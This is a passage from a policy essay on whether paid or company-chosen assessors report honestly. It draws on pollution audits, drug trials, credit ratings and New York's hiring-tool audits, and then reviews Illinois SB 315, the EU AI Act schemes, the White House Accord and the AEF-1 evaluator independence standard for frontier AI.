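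The reform also changed what the plants did. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished plants, which meant that accurate reports mainly threatened the worst polluters. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 per cent of the time. It did so less than 10 per cent of the time for plants less than 50 per cent over the limit.

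### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the reform's different parts, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. The study had only 473 plants, too few to test each part on its own.

The pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors also became more accurate at plants in the usual system after engineers had re-tested one of their clients there, presumably because they realised they could be checked again. These changes hint that pay and re-testing affect what auditors report, but neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have caused them.

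Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depended on one another. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can pick a lenient one. If a regulator assigns auditors but the fee is too low, the auditors can't afford to take the readings. If the fee is higher but nobody checks the auditors' work, they can keep the extra money without taking the readings. This is plausible, and it means the Gujarat experiment doesn't prove that central payment works by itself. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

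### Drug trials and their sponsors

Researchers have studied sponsorship far more often in medicine, though usually without experiments. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combines 75 papers that compare company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 27 per cent more often and reached favourable conclusions 34 per cent more often. So if 50 of every 100 other studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

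Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, rates the evidence for the first finding as moderate quality and for the second as low. It found no clear difference in harmful side effects, but it had only four papers and rates that evidence as very low quality. The true difference could be large in either direction.

The sponsored studies looked at least as careful as the others, and they were more likely to report adequate blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, which a reader who checked only the methods would have missed.

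Companies may also pay mainly for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, which would make sponsored results look better without any bias. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different funders. For example, the drug company Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of the three trials that others funded.

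On average, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. It performed best in its trial about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent when its maker wasn't involved. Yet the sponsored trials enrolled similar patients and used similar doses. Most of the difference arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did badly were less likely to be published. The difference shrank after leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, although other rules and habits changed around the same time.

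A set of trials can mislead doctors even if every researcher reports honestly, because the company has some control over which results doctors see.

*Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* looks at papers that pool the results of many trials. Forty per cent of the industry-supported papers recommended the new drug without reservation, against 22 per cent of the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. An earlier comparison by the same group, which matched papers closely by drug and disease, did find a significant difference.

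### Accountants and credit-rating agencies

*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) cites Enron and Wirecard as reasons not to let AI companies rely on internal testing alone. But outside auditors had approved both companies' accounts, which makes them awkward examples. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. EY approved Wirecard's accounts for years before €1.9 billion of the company's cash turned out to be missing. These cases show that a paid third party can fail badly, but they don't show how often fees are to blame.

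Larger studies of accountants have had mixed results. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that American companies that bought more consulting from their auditors showed more signs of having manipulated their earnings. The same year, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam found no significant link between consulting fees and whether auditors warned that a struggling client might not survive. Both findings could be right, because an auditor may give way on a small accounting estimate that nobody will notice but still warn of a looming bankruptcy that could end in a lawsuit. Neither group could assign fees at random, though, so the companies that bought more consulting may have differed in other ways.

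The evidence on credit ratings is more consistent. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average until S&P also started charging issuers, and then S&P's ratings rose to match. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar comparison from more recent years, in which the gap between an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency's ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. They also cite a study of complex mortgage-era securities at one agency, where the team that monitored old ratings judged the securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients.

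### New York City's bias audits

The fullest record of mandatory AI audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have them independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tools. Each employer chooses and pays its auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the outcome.

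The auditor calculates pass-rate ratios like BABL AI's for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, a score above the median counts as a pass. A tool can't fail the audit, so an employer can publish a very poor ratio and keep using the tool, though the employer risks a discrimination claim under other laws. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

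Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in autumn 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for an audit report and a notice to applicants. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

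The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might have emailed its notice to applicants. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". When the team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

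The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8, the four-fifths mark that pymetrics also used. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several audit firms also said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. Employers have a motive to hide bad results, since the city's fines top out at $1,500 a day per violation and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. This resembles the selective publication in the drug trials Oostrom studied, although nobody has been able to collect the missing audits and measure the effect.

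*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits from 44 reports. More than half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one is enough to count, so this result contradicts the earlier findings less than it seems to. Still, the larger sample shows that employers and vendors sometimes publish unflattering numbers.

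Gerchick and colleagues found bigger problems in the data behind the ratios. In 83 per cent of the audits, sex or race was unknown for some applicants, and in several it was unknown for more than half. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to the group being examined, 70 per cent of the ratios could really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure would be 28 per cent. Some audits didn't use real applicants at all, and at least one used scores from a random-number generator, which can't show how a tool treats people.

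Even with perfect data, the required measure can miss bias in who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two groups' rates is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 and 80 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

The city's enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review of the city agency responsible for the law by the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog. The agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency mostly waited for complaints, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls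 to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

### Company-paid audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large platforms and search engines pay for an outside audit every year. The platform chooses the auditor, but by law the fee can't depend on the result. The same firm can't do the audit for more than ten years in a row, and it can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit.

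In some of the first round of reports, published in late 2024, auditors concluded that a platform had failed to meet particular obligations, so being paid by the platform did not stop them from reporting failures. It is much harder to tell how much they missed. In Gujarat, engineers exposed the false reports by repeating the measurements. The Digital Services Act doesn't provide for routine re-tests, although the European Commission can conduct its own investigation of a platform. Auditors also have to decide whether a platform's measures against risks to society are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and two honest firms could disagree about that.

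Researchers disagree about the value of the arrangement. Hartmann and colleagues, who argue for involving civil society, expect little from it. Soder and Oueslati see the Act as a precedent for AI because it required yearly outside audits of a sensitive technology when few firms had experience assessing it. That is a good argument that such audits are feasible, but not that they are accurate.

### Biased auditors, narrow laws and weak enforcement

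People who read about New York's disappointing results may blame auditors who depend on employers for their fees. But a bad outcome can have other causes, and more independent auditors would fix only one of them:

| Failure | What goes wrong | How to detect it | Where the evidence is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased auditor | The report is kinder than a fair test would justify | Have someone else repeat the test | Gujarat |
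| Narrow legal scope | An honest report leaves out the harm that matters | Compare the required questions with the ways the system can hurt people | New York |
| Weak enforcement | Nobody acts on missing or alarming reports | Count the violations that the authorities overlooked | New York |

For example, a hiring tool might reject qualified applicants because they are disabled. Local Law 144 covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a fully independent auditor could do everything the law requires without noticing. An auditor's honesty also makes no difference if the employer doesn't post the audit.

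Some auditors in New York may be biased too. Gerchick and colleagues describe one firm that states whether a tool has "passed" its tests, and they found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. But a scrupulous firm could have the same published record if its clients hid the failures. To tell the difference, someone would have to repeat the audits, including the unpublished ones, with the employers' own data.

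### How much of this applies to frontier AI?

Oostrom's finding about publication carries over best to AI, because frontier AI companies often control which outside findings the public sees. The results suggest that this can distort the overall picture even if each assessor is honest. For example, a company could commission five assessments and mention only the three that went well, without publishing anything false.

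The size of the effect in Gujarat doesn't carry over to frontier AI assessments. An auditor there had to record a pollution reading, which an engineer with the same equipment could check ten days later. A frontier assessor may have to judge whether the risk of a catastrophe is "very low", which no instrument can measure. Someone with access to the same model could repeat METR's benchmark tests, but couldn't check its judgement that way. Soder and Oueslati note that testers of general-purpose AI have great discretion over their methods, which gives them ways to bias the results. Looser standards probably leave more room for bias than the pollution auditors had, and certainly make it harder to prove.

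METR and some other frontier assessors take no fee, so the evidence about fees doesn't apply to them directly. But the companies they assess still choose them. Under the Gujarat reform, plants no longer paid or chose their auditors, so we can't tell from it how much removing only the fee would help. Duflo and colleagues expected central payment to achieve little if plants could still pick their auditors. By that reasoning, METR's refusal of fees helps but leaves an important part of the problem in place.

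On the other hand, METR's influence depends heavily on its reputation, while a pollution auditor in Gujarat was one of dozens selling much the same cheap report. Duflo and colleagues think auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in markets with only a few firms. They add that, in the United States, that incentive hasn't been enough to keep reporting reliable without oversight.

Accurate reports may also change companies' behaviour less in AI than they did in Gujarat, where the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity. Few findings about a frontier model expose its developer to a penalty like that, so AI companies may respond mainly to embarrassment. Embarrassment seems to have worked after *Gender Shades*, but it depends on the public hearing about the problem.

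Nearly all of this evidence concerns leniency towards whoever pays. Little of it bears on the other pressures on frontier assessors, such as friendships with company staff, free use of models, or a strong belief that AI is dangerous. An experiment like Gujarat's would be hard to run on these assessors because there are only a handful of frontier companies. But a second team with the same access could do back-checks and look for findings that were too harsh as well as too lenient.

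## What do laws and government schemes require of assessors?

New York City employers and the EU's largest online platforms already have to hire outside auditors. Frontier AI companies have mostly been free to decide whether outsiders assess them at all, but governments have begun to change that. Four schemes matter most, and their terms differ widely:

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice | Notified bodies under the EU AI Act | White House Accord |
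|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what is assessed | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in annual revenue | The most capable general-purpose models, if the developer signs | Some biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Who can assess | A third party with demonstrated competence | Skilled evaluators with good information security | Bodies that a national authority has approved | An "auditor or evaluator" |
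| Independence | No financial interest in either direction | Independent of the developer | Independent of the provider and its competitors, with no conflicting consultancy work | "Independent", with no definition |
| Who pays | The developer | No set rule | The provider | The company that hires the auditor |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | A summary, in some cases | A certificate, for some systems | No stated requirement |
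| Start | January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Hiring by 31 December 2026 |

### Illinois SB 315

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier AI companies. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and exceed a revenue threshold. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. Once a year, an auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied.

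The company writes the framework, so the audit is only as strict as the company makes it. Suppose one company promises 500 hours of expert red teaming before each release, and another promises "appropriate testing". If both stopped at 400 hours, the auditor could easily show that the first had broken its promise, but would struggle to show that the second had. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The Act limits the problem a little by listing ten subjects that a framework must cover and by requiring a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, but it doesn't require the auditor to test a model.

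The company can pay its auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither can have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define that phrase. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would presumably stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, but not from auditing OpenAI. The ban doesn't mention an auditor's donors, so it might not cover a non-profit whose funders own shares in the company. Accenture would be a harder case, because its Claude business does better when Anthropic does, whether or not it owns Anthropic shares.

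Unlike the Digital Services Act, SB 315 lets an auditor sell other services to the company it audits and keep auditing it for as many years as the company likes. Income from those services could give the auditor a financial reason to be lenient. The auditor must, however, name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the company can make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets, though they could also make it hard for an audit firm to keep the evidence someone else would need to check its work.

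Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The state is also entitled to request only a redacted copy, so officials might have to go to court to find out whether a company had hidden an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret.

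Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the audit, framework and incident-reporting rules. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company the audit rule covers, and up to $3 million for later ones. The state's emergency-management agency can charge a large developer $1,000 a day for not filing a yearly statement of its owners and contacts, or for not correcting false information in it. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

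### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

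California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A company that used none can say so and still comply. Journalists and customers can ask about the disclosure, but it doesn't give them an assessment of the model. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. California protects employees who report dangers, which might bring some violations to light. New York's law has no such protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

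Illinois may do some of this checking for the other two states, because a company will probably use much the same framework everywhere and Illinois requires it to publish the audit. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, so an Illinois auditor's findings could help California's attorney general build a case.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It doesn't require outside evaluators. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds that requirement for companies that sign it. Signing is optional, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

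Signatories must test a model themselves and also have qualified outside evaluators test it. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect any confidential business information they receive. A signatory can go without an outside evaluator in two cases.

One exemption applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has good reason to consider acceptable. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks or have other differences likely to increase the risk. A cheaper, smaller version of an existing model could qualify. The exemption seems well targeted, because a company's most capable new model would normally score too high to qualify.

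The other case is when the company has looked early enough and still can't find a qualified evaluator. One example the code gives of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then explain to the EU's AI Office why it had no outside evaluator, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

While the code was still in draft, interface, a think tank, proposed a similar exemption, available to companies after a four-week search. It argued that requiring outside assessment by default would give new evaluators the confidence to enter the market, while the exemption would allow for how few there were. An exemption could keep a shortage of evaluators from delaying a harmless release, but a company could also exploit it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, such as three days of access and no right to publish,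 and then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office should therefore ask what the company offered as well as how long it searched.

The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the company's own report on the model. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

After a model's release, the code gives outside evaluators some of the protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the released model, its chains of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. They can't sue these evaluators or close their accounts in retaliation for good-faith testing, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's contracts with its embedded assessors let it request delays,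 but its announcement gave no time limit.

The code relies on the AI Act for enforcement. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order a recall. If a company turns an evaluator away, the evaluator could complain to the Commission. METR has no authority with those powers to complain to in the United States.

### Notified bodies under the AI Act

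For some high-risk systems, the AI Act requires an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has examined and approved. Only notified bodies can do these assessments, according to *Notification*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

Under the EU's AI Act, most high-risk systems don't need an outside assessor. The developer of software for hiring or credit scoring checks its own product. A developer of facial-recognition software can usually do the same if it fully applies the EU's official technical standards. If those standards don't exist or the developer departs from them, it needs a notified body, which is an outside assessor designated by a member state. Notified bodies will therefore have more work if the standards arrive late. For AI in a medical device or a lift, whether an outside assessment is needed depends on the existing law on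 that product.

The AI Act's independence rules are the strictest of the four schemes. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets them out. A notified body must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design, develop or market such systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. Under a similar rule for frontier evaluators, Anthropic's stake in Goodfire would probably have been grounds for objecting to Goodfire's work at OpenAI.

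But the provider still chooses and pays the notified body. The main exception is biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where a public market-surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For many stand-alone systems, the public can see a copy of the certificate in an EU database, but not the assessment behind it. A certificate lasts up to four years for a stand-alone system and up to five for AI in a product.

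These duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for products. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, partly because member states had been slow to approve assessors and the standards weren't ready.

The delay gives notified bodies time to hire and apply for approval, but less reason to hurry, since nobody has to buy their services yet. It also has a more lasting effect, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the developer later makes significant changes to the design. A facial-recognition system first sold in mid-2027, for example, may never need an assessment, although it would have had to comply under the original timetable.

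### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, outside assessment, and a board committee to oversee all of this. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no law enforces it. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later (NPR, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

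Under the third commitment, each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls work as intended. The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives no criteria for judging the auditor's independence or competence. The auditor reports to the board committee, so management doesn't have sole control of the findings, but the commitment doesn't mention sharing them with the public.

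On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for their controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish.

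An audit needs criteria, but under these dates a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards. The auditor could point out gaps in the draft standards, but it would then be checking standards it had helped to write.

The words "or evaluator" make the pledge easier to keep. OpenAI already counts its four embedded assessors towards the Accord, and Anthropic could cite METR and Accenture. A six-week study of selected tests and a full audit of a company's controls might both count, though the study would provide little evidence of whether the controls work.

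One critic, Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, went further and told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers can reduce AI's harms. The Accord could still be useful if it gets companies with no regular outside assessor to find one. It could also do some harm if legislators take it as a reason to delay a law that properly defines "independent".

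### Should governments do the testing themselves?

All four schemes rely largely on assessors outside government. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Merlin Stein and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes, including those for nuclear safety and the life sciences, and recommends splitting the work between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies should take part directly in the safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could do black-box tests and audits of governance and security more efficiently, under public oversight.

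Stein and colleagues argue that governments should run the most sensitive tests because the risks are large, the information is secret and checking companies' claims is expensive. For example, testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may require facts that no government would give a private firm. A public body can also act on evidence that it can't publish, as bank examiners do.

Public bodies need their own experts even when they delegate the work. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's staff weren't third parties, so the case doesn't show that private auditors fail, but a regulator that relies on anyone else's assessments has to know enough to question them. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States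 or the EU might need hundreds of staff for AI audits.

The two best-known government testers have little power. One is the UK's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, which tests frontier models and publishes software that other evaluators use. The government did not set it up as a regulator, and it depends on companies for access, so it can't insist on more time with a model or on seeing the final safeguards.

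The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical-weapons risks. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with it in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By then CAISI had reportedly completed dozens of evaluations, some on unreleased models (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

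In June 2026, Trump ordered a system for reviewing new models before release. The government gets up to 30 days with a model, but companies choose whether to take part, and officials can't block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Thirty days is longer than outside testers have often had. The White House planned to share the criteria only with selected companies, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), so the public won't know what standards a model met if it passes.

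Government testers have conflicts of interest too. The Trump administration wants American companies to beat China's, and on the day Trump signed the Accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. An official who finds a serious fault in a leading American model may have to report it to people who don't want to hear about it. Politics can also disrupt the work. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, a CAISI director who used to work at Anthropic and OpenAI, was out of the job after four days.

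Stein and colleagues' division of labour makes sense only if the public body has a legal right of access. A government tester that depends on invitations has much the same problem as METR, and also faces political pressure. The European Commission is in a stronger position because the AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. METR already does some contract work for the AI Office, so the same small group of people may be involved either way.

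### Will there be enough assessors?

Illinois probably won't run out of eligible auditors. Perhaps ten companies will be large enough to need one. If each annual audit took four people six months, the ten audits would need the equivalent of 20 full-time staff, which is more than half of METR's staff but a small job for the accountancy networks. Brundage and colleagues give $1 million as the minimum cost of a level 2 assessment. At that price, the total would start at about $10 million, which companies of this size could easily pay.

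Good auditors will be harder to find. A firm can meet the Illinois competence rule partly by having experience hiring or contracting with people who understand frontier safety. An accountancy network could therefore bring in a few specialists and send mostly generalists to do the audits. The generalists could check whether the right manager signed a release form, but they might not notice that the test behind it was too easy. Illinois has no accreditation scheme to identify firms that can do both.

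The Accord's timetable is much tighter, giving companies four weeks from the December meeting to hire an auditor. The EU code's example of a search for an evaluator lasts about as long. A company that doesn't already work with an AI auditor will find it easiest to hire a large firm it does other business with, which is also the choice most likely to involve a conflict of interest.

The schemes will also compete for the same people. Someone who can judge a test for dangerous biological abilities is useful to an Illinois auditor, an EU evaluator, a government institute and an embedded team. Companies could reduce the demand for these people by using one set of tests for several purposes. SB 315 partly allows this by letting a company follow a federal standard instead, if Illinois finds the standard's audit requirements at least substantially equivalent. No such federal requirement exists yet.

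Notified bodies face a different shortage, mostly of people who understand both AI and a particular product. In October 2025, their medical device association warned that too few organisations would be able to review AI devices (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). The association has an interest in faster approvals for its members, but a similar shortage has happened before. When the EU's new medical device rules took effect in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies were approved to apply them, and the EU later extended some deadlines to the end of 2028.

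If approval takes 18 months, a body that wants to assess stand-alone systems from December 2027 should have applied by June 2026, before the postponement became law. Governments could publish how many applications they have received and how long each takes. That would warn of a shortage while there was still time to train more assessors, so the EU wouldn't have to postpone the duties again.

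## Which safeguards could make assessors more independent?

Most of the new laws and pledges call for independent assessors, but few explain in detail what makes an assessor independent. Evaluators have tried to define independence themselves in AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The organisations that AEF-1 is meant to govern helped to write it. The evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, and METR reports that its staff contributed to the standard.

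### AEF-1

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency, and includes a checklist for the evaluator to fill in. METR used it for its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce used it for an evaluation of how chatbots behave around mental health.

The standard bans some ties and only requires evaluators to disclose others. Under section 2.2, the company that provides the system must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, so a subsidiary of OpenAI could not assess OpenAI. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly, and the checklist covers specific kinds, such as staff who also work for the company. An evaluator with a serious conflict can satisfy section 2.4 by disclosing it, and readers then have to decide how much it matters.

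### Bak-Coleman's objections

After Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's members in November 2026, people involved in the project pointed to AEF-1 as their independence guidelines. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), his reply, lists loopholes in those guidelines.

One possible safeguard is to ask assessors about past and future jobs. The AEF-1 checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left OpenAI last month can truthfully answer no, and so can someone with a job offer from OpenAI. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't mention his old job.

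Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist, but section 2.4 is broader. A recent job at the company is plainly a potential conflict, so the evaluator should disclose it anyway. METR did something similar in its autumn assessment of Anthropic. It answered no to the question about simultaneous employment but disclosed elsewhere in the report that one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Still, people use checklists because they forget things, and the Forum could easily add questions about the past four years and about job talks.

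Section 2.2 of the standard covers control only by the company under assessment, so Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI without breaking it. The evaluator would have to disclose any shares that Anthropic held, as Goodfire would if Anthropic still has its stake in the company. American heart-disease specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug's maker can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. The Forum could close the gap by adding "or its direct competitors" to section 2.2, since the checklist question about jobs already has those words.

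AEF-1 addresses shares that a spouse, partner or dependant holds directly. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister before starting an evaluation organisation, and no checklist question would catch this. A question about siblings and parents would be easy to add. Friendships are harder to cover, because many people in AI safety share offices or houses, and a list of everyone's friends would be of little use to readers. It would be more useful to ask whether an evaluator is close to anyone who runs the company or worked on the system under assessment.

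Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop the hope of future access from influencing an evaluation. This is true of any disclosure rule. Every evaluator that relies on invitations would have to disclose the same thing and would still need the next invitation.

The last objection is that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could ask anyone who supplies more than, say, 5 per cent of its income whether they own over $1 million of shares in a frontier AI company, and publish the answer. Donors wouldn't have to reveal their exact wealth, but some would probably refuse to answer and give their money elsewhere, so this safeguard would cost the evaluator more than new checklist questions.

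Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while medical journals have a conflict-of-interest policy of about one page. That comparison is a little unfair, because AEF-1 also covers access and transparency. Bak-Coleman has a better complaint about the references, nearly all 39 of which concern AI, although medicine has a large literature on conflicts of interest that the Forum could have used.

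### The letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, days after AI companies promised to let evaluators in, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the terms. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Joy Buolamwini of *Gender Shades*, and the heads of several evaluators. Several of their conditions are stricter than what companies have agreed to:

| Condition | How it compares with practice in late 2026 |
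|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and its pay doesn't depend on its findings | Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, has a large business built on Claude |
| Several organisations take part and can say where they disagree | OpenAI has four assessors, but they mostly work on different questions |
| Companies can redact only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's study of research speed |
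| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including funding that survives a dispute | METR has large donations to fall back on, but a start-up with one big client may not |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not "employee-like" |

The ownership condition covers every frontier AI company, so it goes beyond section 2.2 of AEF-1. The condition would clearly rule out an Anthropic-owned evaluator of OpenAI. It's less clear whether a small investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire would count as ownership.

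The limit on redactions may be weaker than it looks. Anthropic said it removed material that could help other developers go faster, and it could probably describe much of that as intellectual property. But the letter also asks that evaluators have prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board, so directors could see evidence that the public can't and ask management about it.

No company has to follow the letter. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed it in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted terms at OpenAI that fall well short of it. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because OpenAI could have invited someone less demanding if Transluce had refused, and Transluce did publish the terms. The Forum's twelve members would have more bargaining power if they all refused contracts below a certain standard, though this might raise concerns under competition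 law.

Terms can improve without a boycott. Anthropic had a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it cannot veto what METR's embedded team publishes.

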